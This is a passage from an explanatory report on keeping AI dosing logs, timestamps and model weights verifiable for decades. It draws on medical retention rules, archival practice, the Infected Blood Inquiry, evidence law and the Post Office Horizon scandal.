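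With two separate chains, the risk of losing both by 2053 would be about 0.6%, but only if their failures are unrelated. A hospital that forgets to renew one will probably forget the other too. It would be better for the hospital to maintain one chain and the manufacturer the other, each with its own reminders and its own contract with an authority.

The hospital can also renew more often than it has to. If each timestamp stays sound for at least five years and the hospital renews every year, it can miss three renewals in a row without harm. The bigger danger is that renewals stop altogether, for example because the hospital merges with another and nobody takes over the contract. Companies sell renewal as a service, and some of these services have legal recognition in the EU, but someone still has to keep paying. The hospital should treat a missed renewal as a fault to fix, as it would a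 failed backup.

Digital proof needs renewing ahead of schedule when an algorithm suddenly looks weak, as 256-bit elliptic curves did in December 2026. AILEX's draft requires every event to have an Ed25519 signature, which uses such a curve, and lists a post-quantum signature only as a future option. An organisation that followed the draft should put a post-quantum timestamp over its existing logs immediately, without waiting to learn exactly what the NSA was told.

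### Entries that are false or missing

Renewal preserves a log exactly as it was when the first outside timestamp covered it, including any mistakes or lies. *NovaFabric* acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise say that once an attacker controls the computer that writes the log, their system can protect earlier entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true.

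The time before the first timestamp matters most, because an outside timestamp exposes entries added afterwards but not false ones already in the log. AILEX's middle level requires an outside timestamp once a day, and its strictest level once an hour. At the middle level, an operator who notices a bad dose in the morning may have until midnight to change the log. The operator could also hide missing outcomes by adding invented error entries, so that the draft's count of attempts and outcomes still balances.

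Some entries are missing because the software doesn't record that kind of event. In ten test scenarios, *NovaFabric* captured every expected call to a model or tool, but its overall completeness score was only about 65% because it doesn't yet capture some other kinds of event.

After four successful renewals, the hospital could prove in 2053 that nobody had changed the newborn's log since March 2031. But if a refused recommendation of 9 mg never reached the log, the renewals would not add it. The prescribing system's own log might show it, but a court could rely on that log only if somebody had timestamped and renewed it too.

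## How hospitals and archives keep records for decades

A renewed timestamp will be useless in 2053 if nobody can find or open the newborn's log. Hospitals and archives have had to keep records for decades, and they have lost many of them.

### Periods that follow the patient

Medical retention periods depend mostly on the patient's age and how slowly the disease develops, and hardly at all on how long the computer system lasts. England's National Health Service (NHS) lists its minimum periods for care records in *Appendix II* of its records code, last edited in May 2026. The table compares some of them with EU and American rules.

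| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Most adult health records (NHS) | 8 years |
| Children's records (NHS) | Until the 25th birthday, or the 26th if the patient was 17 when treatment ended |
| Maternity records (NHS) | 25 years |
| Long-term illness, or illness that may recur (NHS) | 20 years, or 10 years after death |
| Cancer records (NHS) | 30 years from diagnosis, or 8 years after death |
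| Clinical trial master files (EU) | 25 years after the trial ends |
| Medical device documentation (EU) | 10 years after the last device covered by the declaration goes on the market, or 15 for implants |
| Workers' exposure to toxic substances (US) | 30 years |
| Medical records of exposed workers (US) | Length of employment plus 30 years |

OSHA, the workplace safety agency, sets the American periods. Asbestos can cause cancer forty years after a worker breathed it in, so a short period would be useless to the people most likely to need the record. If someone works at a company from age 25 to 65, the company must keep their medical record until they would be 95.

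Under the EU's device rules, the retention period starts instead when the product is last sold. If the manufacturer sells the dosing software under the same declaration until September 2035, it must keep the documentation until September 2045. If the software ran inside an implant, the date would be September 2050.

A trial master file is the set of documents that lets an inspector check how researchers ran a clinical trial. The EU article *Archiving of the clinical trial master file* requires the sponsor and the investigator to keep it for at least 25 years. According to the UK government's *Archiving and retention of clinical trial records*, the UK now generally requires 25 years too, under rules that took full effect on 28 April 2026, but the old five-year minimum still covers trials whose sponsors applied before then. If two British trials end on the same day in 2027, one sponsor might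 therefore have to keep its file until 2032 and the other until 2052.

TGA's *Guideline on the content, management and archiving of the clinical trial master* (2024), the Australian regulator's copy of a European text, also applies to vendors and service providers that take on part of the sponsor's job. The AI Act places no comparable duty on the company that hosts the dosing software's language model.

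The novelty of a treatment or service can justify keeping its records longer. *Appendix II* tells hospitals to discuss the long-term preservation of records of pioneering treatment with an archive. The Tavistock and Portman NHS trust keeps adult gender identity records permanently because the service is still emerging, according to its *Records retention schedule*. The same reasoning would apply to records from the first hospitals that let a language model recommend doses for newborns.

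The NHS also forbids automatic deletion. Under *Management of records when the minimum retention period is reached*, staff must first consider whether anyone still needs the record for care, legal or audit reasons. Nobody could review every AI log individually, but a hospital could review them in groups, such as all the logs from one software version.

### The newborn's chart under the NHS rule

If the newborn's hospital followed the NHS rule, it would have to keep the chart until the child's 25th birthday, 27 February 2056. That is almost 25 years after the dose and two and a half years after the last product claim expires. The AI Act's firm minimum for keeping the log of the same dose is six months.

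The NHS list of care records has no entry for AI logs. A hospital could reasonably treat the 6 mg recommendation as part of the child's record, because a doctor acted on it. But it might classify the tool calls and version numbers as technical data and delete them much sooner. To avoid this, it could make the child's date of birth one of the fields that set the log's deletion date.

The NHS rule works well for a child whose injury appears late, but a lawsuit filed in 2053 could still be unresolved in 2056. The hospital would then have to keep the chart past the normal date, which it could easily do once it knew about the claim.

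### What the Infected Blood Inquiry found

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, contaminated blood and blood products infected more than 30,000 NHS patients with HIV or hepatitis viruses. Many later needed proof of a transfusion to get financial support. One woman remembers having a transfusion during labour on 23 May 1986. Doctors diagnosed her hepatitis C in 2016, five years after the 25-year minimum retention period for maternity records had ended. The hospital still had doctors' notes for the days before and after, but nothing for the 23rd.

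The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) attributes most missing records to ordinary failures. Hospitals closed or merged, patients changed their names, and departments kept separate files that nobody put back. A fire at a commercial storage site in London in 2006 destroyed about 242,000 medical records from one NHS trust. Copying also caused losses. A Swansea consultant testified that data from an old laboratory computer was copied to microfiche that later could not be recovered. Staff of the national haemophilia database archived some paper forms without entering all the details in the database, and did not tell the patients until 2019.

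Some records survived by luck. One man had heard there was no evidence he had ever had a transfusion. Then a hospital employee found his file, which the hospital should have destroyed three years earlier, and it proved his claim.

Hospitals often couldn't establish what had happened to a missing file. One man who asked for his wife's medical notes was told that a sewage leak had destroyed them before 2003. When he pointed out that somebody had read them on microfiche in 2003, he was told instead that they had been routinely destroyed after fifteen years. The trust could find no information about a leak, because it kept its own administrative records for only seven to ten years. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *Inquiry Presentation on the Destruction and Retention of Medical Records* (2022) describes the same difficulty across the NHS. A hospital that deletes an AI log should therefore write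 a short note of what it deleted, when and under which rule, and keep that note much longer than the log.

The pattern of gaps can also be evidence that records were removed deliberately. Poor filing should lose records roughly at random, but some patients' files had gaps at exactly the time of their infection or diagnosis. The Infected Blood Inquiry thought it possible that staff had removed some records to protect themselves, but could not reach a firm conclusion in any individual case. An auditor could check AI logs the same way. If a hospital has lost the logs of 2% of all its AI sessions but 30% of those that later led to a complaint, the losses were probably not all accidental.

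Government papers were lost as well. Between 1994 and 1998 a government records office destroyed the files of an advisory committee on the safety of blood, because somebody in the health department had marked them for destruction. The committee had considered when to start screening donations for hepatitis C, which the UK did later than some other developed countries. An internal audit blamed an inexperienced employee. The Infected Blood Inquiry rejected that explanation and tentatively concluded that a civil servant had more likely than not chosen the files because of what they contained about the delays.

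Whoever did this used the department's normal disposal procedure. Digital signatures would not have helped, because they can't stop anyone from destroying a file. The forms that authorised the destruction survived and became important evidence. An official had warned the department's lawyers in June 1995 that one file was gone. The Inquiry thinks the other 13 would probably have survived if anyone had recalled them then.

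The department eventually recovered a large share of its missing papers on infected blood, as originals or copies. Some came back from the solicitors of patients who had sued it, but many had been in its own cupboards and filing cabinets, outside the official filing system. In late 2006 staff also found two data cartridges from the patients' lawsuit of 1989 to 1991. The department had no equipment to read them, and when it arranged for someone else to read them, one was corrupted.

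### When a hospital replaces its record system

Electronic records have an advantage over paper because their audit trails can show who changed or deleted an entry. But an audit trail often exists only in the system that made it, so a hospital that moves patient data to a new system can easily leave the trail behind.

In an earlier example, a database upgrade in 2036 rounded the newborn's weight from 1.2 kg to 1 kg. If the hospital then moved the rounded data to a new system and switched off the old one, a doctor in 2040 would see 1 kg and have no sign that the chart had once contained 1.2 kg.

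*Appendix II* partly deals with this. Some systems can delete individual records on schedule and leave a stub that shows the deletion. When a hospital retires a system that can't do this, it must lock users out and keep the system and its audit trails for the full retention period of the last entry. If the last entry concerned a baby born in September 2036, the hospital would have to keep everything until September 2061. The rule is less clear about audit trails in systems that can delete individual records.

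European guidance on clinical trials is firmer. ECRIN's *Guideline on the content, management and archiving of the clinical trial master*, a research network's summary, says the archive must include the audit trails and stay accessible for the whole retention period. The organisation can, for example, keep the original system running, emulate it or move the data to new formats. Anyone who moves the data must verify that nothing was lost, including the information about each record.

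### What an archive has to preserve

Digital archivists have a standard model for preserving records long-term, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS, ISO 14721). Space agencies developed it. They faced the problem early because they can't repeat a mission to replace lost data.

Under OAIS, an archive first decides who its future readers will be and what they will already know. It then stores each file with whatever else those readers need to understand it. To understand the newborn's log entry "cfg 14, r3, 6.0", they need the manufacturer's list of codes. If the list is a PDF, they also need software that opens PDFs, or a description of the format from which somebody could write such software. The archive keeps adding material until its readers can understand all of it using what they already know, such as English. It also has to notice when their knowledge changes, because an expert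 witness in 2053 may not know what a system prompt was.

The archive also stores each file's origin, history and access rights, along with some means of detecting damage, usually a hash. In a fixity check, a computer recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. This detects damage but can't repair it, so the archive needs other copies.

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year. The chance of losing everything over thirty years is then:

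- 26% with one copy;
- 1.8% with three copies that nobody checks;
- about 0.003% with three copies, if the archive checks them every year and replaces any that have failed.

The figures assume that copies fail independently. Three copies in one data centre, under one administrator's password, could all disappear in an afternoon.

Stanford University's LOCKSS system, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", has helped libraries preserve electronic journals since about 2000. Each library holds its own copies, and the libraries' computers regularly compare them by voting. One computer sends a new random number to a sample of the others, and each returns a hash of its copy combined with that number. Because the number is new, a computer that has lost the journal can't reuse an old hash. If nearly all the votes disagree with the first computer's copy, it replaces that copy with a good one.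 If the votes are split, it alerts a person. The designers limited how fast this process runs, so that an attacker would need a long time to corrupt most of the copies. They also avoided long-term secret keys, because keys can leak.

Hospitals can't send patients' logs to dozens of libraries, but the newborn's hospital, the manufacturer and an outside custodian could each hold the same encrypted file and compare hashes in this way. The comparison would not reveal a log that was already false when the hospital first sent it out.

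### New formats and old software

In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on laser discs to mark 900 years since William the Conqueror's Domesday Book. Within about fifteen years, hardly any working machines could read the discs, though scholars could still read the original book. Researchers rescued the survey by writing an emulator, a program that makes a modern computer behave like an old one.

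An archive can also migrate files, which means converting them to newer formats. Migration is usually cheaper than emulation, and readers can open the result with ordinary software, but each conversion can lose part of the original. Emulation leaves the original file unchanged and preserves how the software behaved, but somebody must keep a licensed copy of every program involved, and the emulator itself will one day stop working.

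Migration also breaks signatures. Suppose the doctor who accepted the newborn's dose is called Müller. Computers store text as numbers, and an older format stores "ü" as the single number 252. The newer UTF-8 format stores it as two numbers, 195 and 188. A toy hash could add up all the numbers and keep the last two digits:

| Format | Numbers stored for "Müller" | Sum | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|---|
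| Older format | 77, 252, 108, 108, 101, 114 | 760 | 60 |
| UTF-8 | 77, 195, 188, 108, 108, 101, 114 | 891 | 91 |

Both files show the same name on screen. But the hospital signed 60 in 2031, so the signature doesn't match the converted file. Software that checks the signature can't distinguish a harmless conversion from a forgery. A new timestamp on the converted file would only prove this version existed on the day of the conversion.

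Researchers have tried to design hashes that survive a change of format. The national archives of the UK, Estonia and Norway tested one for video in a project called ARCHANGEL. A neural network computed a fingerprint from the pictures and sound, and the fingerprint was meant to stay the same in a new format but change if somebody edited the content. The archives shared the fingerprints on a blockchain. A network trained to recognise edits may miss a subtle one, so this gives weaker protection than SHA-256. For text, it is simpler to fix a standard form in advance and always hash that form. Readers would then also need the rules for producing that form.

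### Signatures or custody

Archivists disagree about whether to keep old signatures verifiable. Some want readers to be able to check the original signature for as long as the record exists. Others would check it once, when the record arrives, write down the result, and then rely on the archive's chain of custody.

The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson made the case for custody in 1922, arguing that people can trust old records because responsible custodians have held them without a break. Luciana Duranti, who leads the InterPARES research project on digital records, has argued that digital signatures protect a record as it travels between people but are unsuited to protecting it over time. The strongest argument for custody is that the best time to check a signature is soon after signing. In 2031 the certificate authority still exists, its revocation list is available, and the signer can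 answer questions. An archive that carefully records the result at that time may have better evidence than a court that tries to repeat the check in 2053. Custody also tolerates mistakes, whereas a single missed renewal can permanently ruin a signature.

The strongest argument for preserving signatures is that custodians sometimes lose, change or destroy records, and outsiders often can't tell. The health department, for example, was the official custodian of the blood committee's files. One dishonest employee can change or destroy records even in an institution that deserves its good reputation. With a working signature and timestamp, a stranger can check that a file is unchanged without trusting anyone who has held it since it was signed.

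Official policies differ:

- The US National Archives allows both. In guidance from 2000, it let agencies either keep the ability to check signatures again or keep documents, gathered around the time of signing, which show that the signature was valid. It considered the documents easier to maintain as technology changes. For permanent records, it required the signer's name and the date in readable text.
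- The National Archives of Australia set out an approach in 2002 in which it converts records to open formats and keeps the original files as well, so it can still check a signature on the original.
- German law favours signatures. Where there is a need, holders of signed data must protect it again before the old signatures lose their security. The federal cybersecurity office publishes a technical guideline for doing this.
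- France favours custody for notaries' deeds. Under a 2005 decree, a deed in the notaries' electronic archive remains an original even if the archive has converted it to another format.

A 2024 EU law combines the two approaches. It lets companies offer a "qualified" archiving service under official supervision, and it presumes that records kept there are intact and come from the stated source. The service must protect records against alteration, but it may change their format.

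The better approach depends mainly on whether the custodian has a stake in the record. A national archive has no reason to alter a dosing log, so its account of what it received in 2031 would be credible. A hospital or manufacturer that the family is suing can't expect anyone to rely on its custody alone. Companies with this kind of stake hold most AI records, so they need signatures and outside timestamps much more than a national archive does.

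### The two approaches applied to an AI transcript

A transcript is mostly plain text, which is among the easiest files to preserve. A hospital that stores the transcript as UTF-8 from the start may never have to convert it. Images and scanned guidelines in the session are more likely to need conversion.

Conversion can still change what a transcript proves. Suppose the log shows that the pump started at 14:05:10.2 and that Dr Müller clicked "accept" at 14:05:10.7. In 2045, the archive converts the log for a new system that drops fractions of a second and sorts entries with the same time alphabetically. Both entries now show 14:05:10, and "accept" comes before "pump". The archive's staff compare the text of both versions, find every entry and record a successful conversion. Their custody record is honest, but the converted file no longer shows that the pump started before Dr Müller approved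 it.

The hospital can easily prevent this by never discarding the original file. Experts can read the converted copy, and check the original and its renewed timestamps when a detail matters. Signatures alone wouldn't be enough either, since they don't record what "r3" meant or why the staff converted the file. The custody history belongs in the archive too, with its own hash and timestamp, because somebody might want to alter it later.

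### The two approaches applied to a model's weights

Custody is much weaker evidence of integrity for model weights than for text. An archivist who reads a transcript can notice a missing page, but nobody can spot a change by looking at 70 billion numbers. An insider could retrain the model slightly so that it no longer swaps the digits of a baby's weight. The file would stay the same size, and the model would still work. Comparing the file's hash with one timestamped by an outside party in 2031 would immediately reveal the change.

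The proof has to survive changes of format here too. A developer can move weights to a new type of file without changing any of the numbers, but the hash of the file will change. The developer can avoid this problem by hashing each block of numbers separately, in a fixed order and form. But storing the numbers with fewer digits to save space produces a slightly different model, whose behaviour may not match the original's.

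The weights also need software to run them. The calculations are well documented, so a programmer in 2053 could probably write new software, but small differences in rounding could change some of the model's answers. Emulating the original chips and software would avoid this, but it would be slow. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion calculations for each token. If an emulator performs ten billion a second, it takes 14 seconds to produce each token and about two hours to produce a 500-token answer. One computer could rerun the newborn's case a hundred times in just over a week, which is fast enough for a court.

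In either case, researchers need a way to confirm that the revived model behaves like the old one. The developer should therefore store test prompts with the weights, along with the model's answers and the probability it gave each token. These tests need a timestamp from the same period, because someone who tampered with the weights could produce new answers to match.

### Who takes custody when a company fails

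A plan for keeping records until 2053 has to allow for the failure of the company that holds them. The medical and workplace rules cover this more fully than the AI rules do.

| Record | What happens if the holder fails |
|---|---|
| Clinical trial files (EU) | If ownership passes to someone else, the parties must document the transfer, and the new owner takes over the duties |
| Medical device documentation (EU) | The member state must make sure that it stays available to the authorities |
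| Workplace exposure records (US) | They go to the successor company, or if there is none, the employer must tell workers of their right to see the records three months before it closes |
| Patient records of a bankrupt healthcare business (US) | If there is no money to store them, the trustee can destroy them after a year's notice |
| AI Act documentation | The member state must arrange for it to stay available |
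| AI Act logs | No rule in the AI Act |
| Model weights | No general rule |

Anyone who relies on the hospital's copy of a record can lose it if the hospital goes bankrupt. Under the American rule on bankrupt healthcare businesses, the trustee advertises in newspapers, tries to write to every patient, and asks federal agencies to take any records nobody has claimed. If the agencies refuse, the trustee must destroy the records. A family that had moved house and didn't suspect anything was wrong could lose the newborn's chart and log without hearing about it.

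Someone will usually buy valuable data. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business, including its customers' genetic data, for $305 million. Buyers might also want a model's weights, but ten years of dosing logs would bring them mainly storage costs and legal risk.

OAIS requires an archive to plan for its own closure, and the EU's qualified archiving services must have an up-to-date termination plan. Hospitals could put a similar plan in their contracts with AI suppliers. It would name the next custodian and require the supplier to pay for storage in advance, since a bankrupt company can't be expected to pay later. For the dosing software, the manufacturer could send the hospital a full copy of each log as it is written, and both could deposit encrypted copies with an archiving service that neither owns.

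National archives are unlikely to fill this role for private companies. The US National Archives could eventually receive the weights of some models that federal agencies built for themselves, but it has no general duty to take a bankrupt manufacturer's logs. NHS hospitals can offer historically valuable records to approved local archives. Those archives might accept a sample of logs from the first years of AI dosing, but probably not every log.

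The deposit must also include a way to decrypt the files. If the manufacturer held the only key and its last employee wiped the server, the newborn's log could pass every fixity check until 2053 and the archiving service still couldn't read it.

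## How courts judge old computer records

Courts accepted old letters, ledgers and maps as evidence long before cryptographic hashes existed. A judge wants enough reason to believe that a record is what a party claims. A valid signature or timestamp can provide it, but testimony from an engineer who remembers the system, a credible chain of custody or a matching copy in someone else's files may do just as well.

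### Authentication in American courts

US federal courts set a low bar for accepting a record as authentic. The party offering it must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims (Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI*, 2025). The judge only has to decide that a reasonable jury could make that finding, even if the judge would not. The jury then decides how much weight to give the record.

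Suppose the newborn's hospital is in New York and the child sues the manufacturer in federal court in January 2052, when the log is almost 21 years old. The child's lawyers could authenticate the log in several ways.

| Rule | What the lawyers need | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1) | Testimony from someone who knows the log | Whether the witness remembers correctly after two decades |
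| 901(b)(8) | A log at least 20 years old, from the place where one would expect it, with nothing suspicious about it | Whether it is a careful forgery |
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that the logging process gives accurate results | Whether somebody edited the log later |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certificate about the process | Whether the output is correct |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original, usually by its hash | Whether the original had changed before the copying |

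The two certificates date from 2017 and save the cost of bringing a witness to court to confirm something nobody disputes. The other side must get notice and can still object. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts changes to these rules, repeats that a certificate under Rule 902(13) doesn't prevent the other side from arguing that the output is wrong.

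A matching hash under Rule 902(14) shows that a copy is identical to the database it was made from, but the database may have changed before it was copied. If the database upgrade in 2036 rounded the baby's weight to 1 kg and an expert copied the database in 2052, the hashes of the database and the copy would still match. The expert would need a hash from 2031 to detect the change.

Critics say Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authenticity with reliability, since a faulty system can produce a log that is authentic but unreliable. But *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, cites a warning in a 2025 memo to the committee that repealing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine output.

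### Hearsay and the 1998 cut-off

An authentic record can still be inadmissible as hearsay, which is a statement someone made outside the trial that a party now uses to prove that its content is true. The nurse's entry of 1.2 kg is hearsay if the child's lawyers use it to prove the baby's weight. American courts generally don't apply the hearsay rule to entries that a machine generates by itself, because under the rules only a person can make a statement.

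The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants courts to start treating AI statements as hearsay and to use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin's proposal would make little difference to the 6 mg recommendation, because the child's lawyers would use the record to show what the software recommended, not that 6 mg was the right dose. The proposal could matter for a language model's later summary of the session.

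Until 2017, Rule 803(16), the ancient documents exception, exempted any authentic document at least twenty years old from the hearsay rule. The rationale was that after twenty years the witnesses had often died, little paper survived, and whoever wrote the document had probably not done so with the lawsuit in mind. Electronic storage weakened this reasoning. The committee feared that parties would use the exception to bring in masses of unreliable emails and web pages just because someone had kept them for twenty years. It proposed abolishing the exception, but many lawyers objected, so it settled for limiting the exception to documents from before 1998.

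No log from a modern AI system will ever qualify for the hearsay exception for old documents, because that exception has a cut-off date. Rule 901(b)(8) has no cut-off, so age can help to authenticate the log, but it can't exempt a nurse's entry from the hearsay rule. For that, the hospital would usually rely on the exception for business records. It requires the hospital to have made the entry routinely, at about the time of the event, from information supplied by someone who knew the facts. A records custodian or another qualified person has to confirm this, and in 2052 the hospital may struggle to find one. It would help if the hospital had written down in 2031 how its staff and software made these records, and timestamped the description with the log.

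### Proposed Rule 707

The committee has also considered proposed Rule 707, which covers AI output that serves as an expert opinion. A party offering such output without an expert witness would have to prove that it meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* repeats the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis.

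After six months of public comment, the committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the proposal. Furman reports that many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and a few thought there was no problem to solve yet. The committee drafted a narrower version about artificial intelligence that would ordinarily require an expert, but chose to consult technology specialists before publishing it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

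The draft's explanatory note would give companies a reason to keep better records, because judges would look at which records an AI system keeps, what is deleted, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. But Rule 707 probably wouldn't apply to the newborn's log as evidence of what happened in 2031. It would apply if the manufacturer asked another AI system in 2052 whether 6 mg had been safe and offered the answer as evidence without an expert witness.

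### European presumptions

EU law gives some kinds of digital proof an advantage in court. The eIDAS Regulation of 2014, revised in 2024, sets rules for companies that provide electronic signatures, timestamps and similar services. "Qualified" services meet stricter requirements under official supervision.

- With a qualified timestamp, a court presumes that the date and time are accurate and that nobody has changed the data since.
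- A qualified preservation service keeps a qualified signature trustworthy after the technology behind it has aged.
- Records in a qualified archiving service keep their presumption of integrity and authenticity for as long as the service holds them, and the service must be able to issue a report that confirms both.
- Entries in a qualified electronic ledger, which could be a blockchain, get a presumption that they are intact and in the right order.

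A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp just because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on it has to persuade the court that it is sound. With a qualified timestamp, the manufacturer would have to show that the newborn's log had changed. That burden could decide a case in which neither side can prove much after twenty years. But the archive's presumption starts only when the archive receives the record, so it doesn't cover anything that happened to the log before then.

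The regulation doesn't specify what happens to a timestamp's presumption if somebody later breaks the signature scheme behind it. Germany's duty to renew signed data in time should keep the question from arising. The federal cybersecurity office's guideline, TR-ESOR, explains how to renew the data. An archive packs each record with its signatures and the information needed to understand it, builds Merkle trees over the packages, and renews the proof in the two ways that Gondrom and colleagues standardised. The guideline doesn't by itself bind a private hospital, but an expert witness could use it to judge whether the hospital had preserved its proof properly.

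### What the Post Office's Horizon system recorded

All these rules deal mainly with whether a record is genuine. In the British Post Office case, courts made serious errors even though the records were genuine.

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a computer system built by a Fujitsu subsidiary, in its branches across the UK. Horizon recorded every sale, payment and transfer, and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. The subpostmasters who ran most branches were self-employed, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls. If the till held £5,000 less than Horizon's figure, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference or explain where it had gone. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon (Mayer Brown, 2025).

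The system's audit trail would look respectable even today. Fujitsu copied the branches' transactions to a central store and normally kept them for seven years. It calculated a checksum, a simple kind of fingerprint, for each file it stored, and checked it again when somebody retrieved the file.

But the checksums protected whatever Horizon had written, including its mistakes. Between 2000 and 2006, one fault could make a branch's computers record the same internal transfer twice, making the branch seem short of money. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and in the older version of Horizon some of these looked as if the branch had made them. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

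The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000 between 2005 and 2008. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. Shortly before the trial, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed a newly found fault that affected about sixty branches, and they wrote in their notes that it could affect current court cases. The jury heard nothing about it. In many other prosecutions, the Post Office had never retrieved the audit data.

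### When the faults came out

Fujitsu's engineers knew about individual faults in Horizon from the start and kept a log of them. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters. In 2013 independent investigators reported two faults, and a barrister warned the Post Office that its main technical witness had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The barrister also recorded hearing that someone had ordered minutes of a weekly call about Horizon problems to be shredded.

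More than 550 subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that the first version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust". The error log was central to the case. After the hearings, it emerged that thousands of older versions of its entries still existed, although Fujitsu had said they didn't.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Parliament quashed most of the others by an Act that became law on 24 May 2024. Some people are still waiting, because the Act did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports about a hundred such prosecutions.

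Under the seven-year rule, the audit data for Misra's branch would have expired between 2012 and 2015, six to nine years before the court cleared her. The transactions alone would not have cleared her, because an expert also needed the error log to know which faults to look for.

### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone who offered computer evidence in English courts to show that the system was working properly, as the Law Society of Ireland Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon. Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*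 (2025).

This is reasonable for a pocket calculator. With Horizon, it meant that the subpostmasters had to show what was wrong with a system they could not access, while the Post Office and Fujitsu, which did have access, had no matching duty to reveal its weaknesses. Computer Weekly attributes this criticism to the judge in the High Court case.

It is less clear how much harm the presumption itself did. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the Post Office Scandal blog, which has followed the case closely, reports no known instance of anyone quoting the presumption at a subpostmaster's trial. The government has blamed deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which were already against the rules. But a presumption can do harm without anyone quoting it, because a defendant who has to give a reason for doubting the computer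 may need the error log to find one.

Bringing back section 69 would not be enough. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that the tills had been working, and a similar witness could have vouched for Horizon.

Reform has moved slowly. The government's call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the House of Lords debate, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister would act through the rules of criminal procedure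 instead. He also cited a letter from the minister about countries with stricter rules, such as France, where the party offering digital evidence must show that it is reliable and unaltered.

According to EWI, a British institute for expert witnesses, the Ministry of Justice wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. An AI log would be hard to classify because the model generates the 6 mg recommendation and other software records it. Like that software, Horizon seemed only to record data.

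### Keeping the evidence of known faults

A company that keeps an AI system's outputs should therefore keep its records of the system's faults for at least as long. For the dosing software, these would include bug reports, complaints from hospitals, failed tests and the dates of fixes, with every earlier version of each entry. If another hospital reported in 2030 that the software sometimes swapped digits, that report could help the newborn's family more than a perfect timestamp on the log. The fault records need timestamps too, because the manufacturer has a motive to alter them.

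Capture, a Post Office system that ran on floppy disks before Horizon, suggests what happens when information about an old system isn't kept. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that when he first raised Capture, the Post Office had no information about it, and campaigners and former users had to piece together how it had worked (the speech is on Parallel Parliament). At the time of his speech, the first conviction based on Capture was on its way to the Court of Appeal, but the woman convicted had died.

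### Records with broken signatures

Suppose someone breaks RSA in 2040, and in 2043 the family produces a log with a valid RSA signature and an RSA timestamp from 2031. Nobody has renewed the signature or the timestamp. There are two main views on how a court should treat the log.

The strict answer is to treat the log as if it had never had either, because anyone might now be able to forge them and the court can't tell when forgery first became possible. Hospitals and manufacturers would also have a strong reason to renew on time if they knew late proof counted for nothing. Germany's duty to renew fits this view.

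A flexible court would treat the signature as weaker evidence and weigh it with everything else. How much weaker depends on how many potential forgers could have produced it. Suppose the other evidence gives even odds that the log is genuine, and a genuine log would certainly have a valid signature. If only one potential forger in twenty could have produced one by 2043, a valid signature multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, and the judge should be about 95% sure that the log is genuine. If half of them could, the signature only doubles the odds, and the judge should be about 67% sure. Once every forger can do it, the signature adds nothing, and the judge has to rely on the other evidence.

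A judge can't measure such a share and will have to rely on experts, but a party may not find one. In 2005 a magistrate in Sydney dismissed a speeding charge because the roads authority could not find an expert to defend the MD5 hash that protected its camera's photograph. A competent expert could have explained in a few minutes that MD5 collisions don't let anyone alter an existing photograph and keep its hash.

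American judges would probably favor the flexible answer, since they require little proof to authenticate evidence. They may also want more than a general warning before they doubt a record. The committee has drafted a possible Rule 901(c) on deepfakes but is holding it in reserve because few courts have had to deal with them. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had done so, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Under the draft, a party who alleges a fake must first present evidence that could support that finding. The other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers only fakes made with generative AI, but the same two steps would work well for signatures. A manufacturer that merely pointed to the NSA's warning of December 2026 would fail the first step, but it might succeed if it could show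 that no other copy of the log existed and that this one had surfaced only in 2041.

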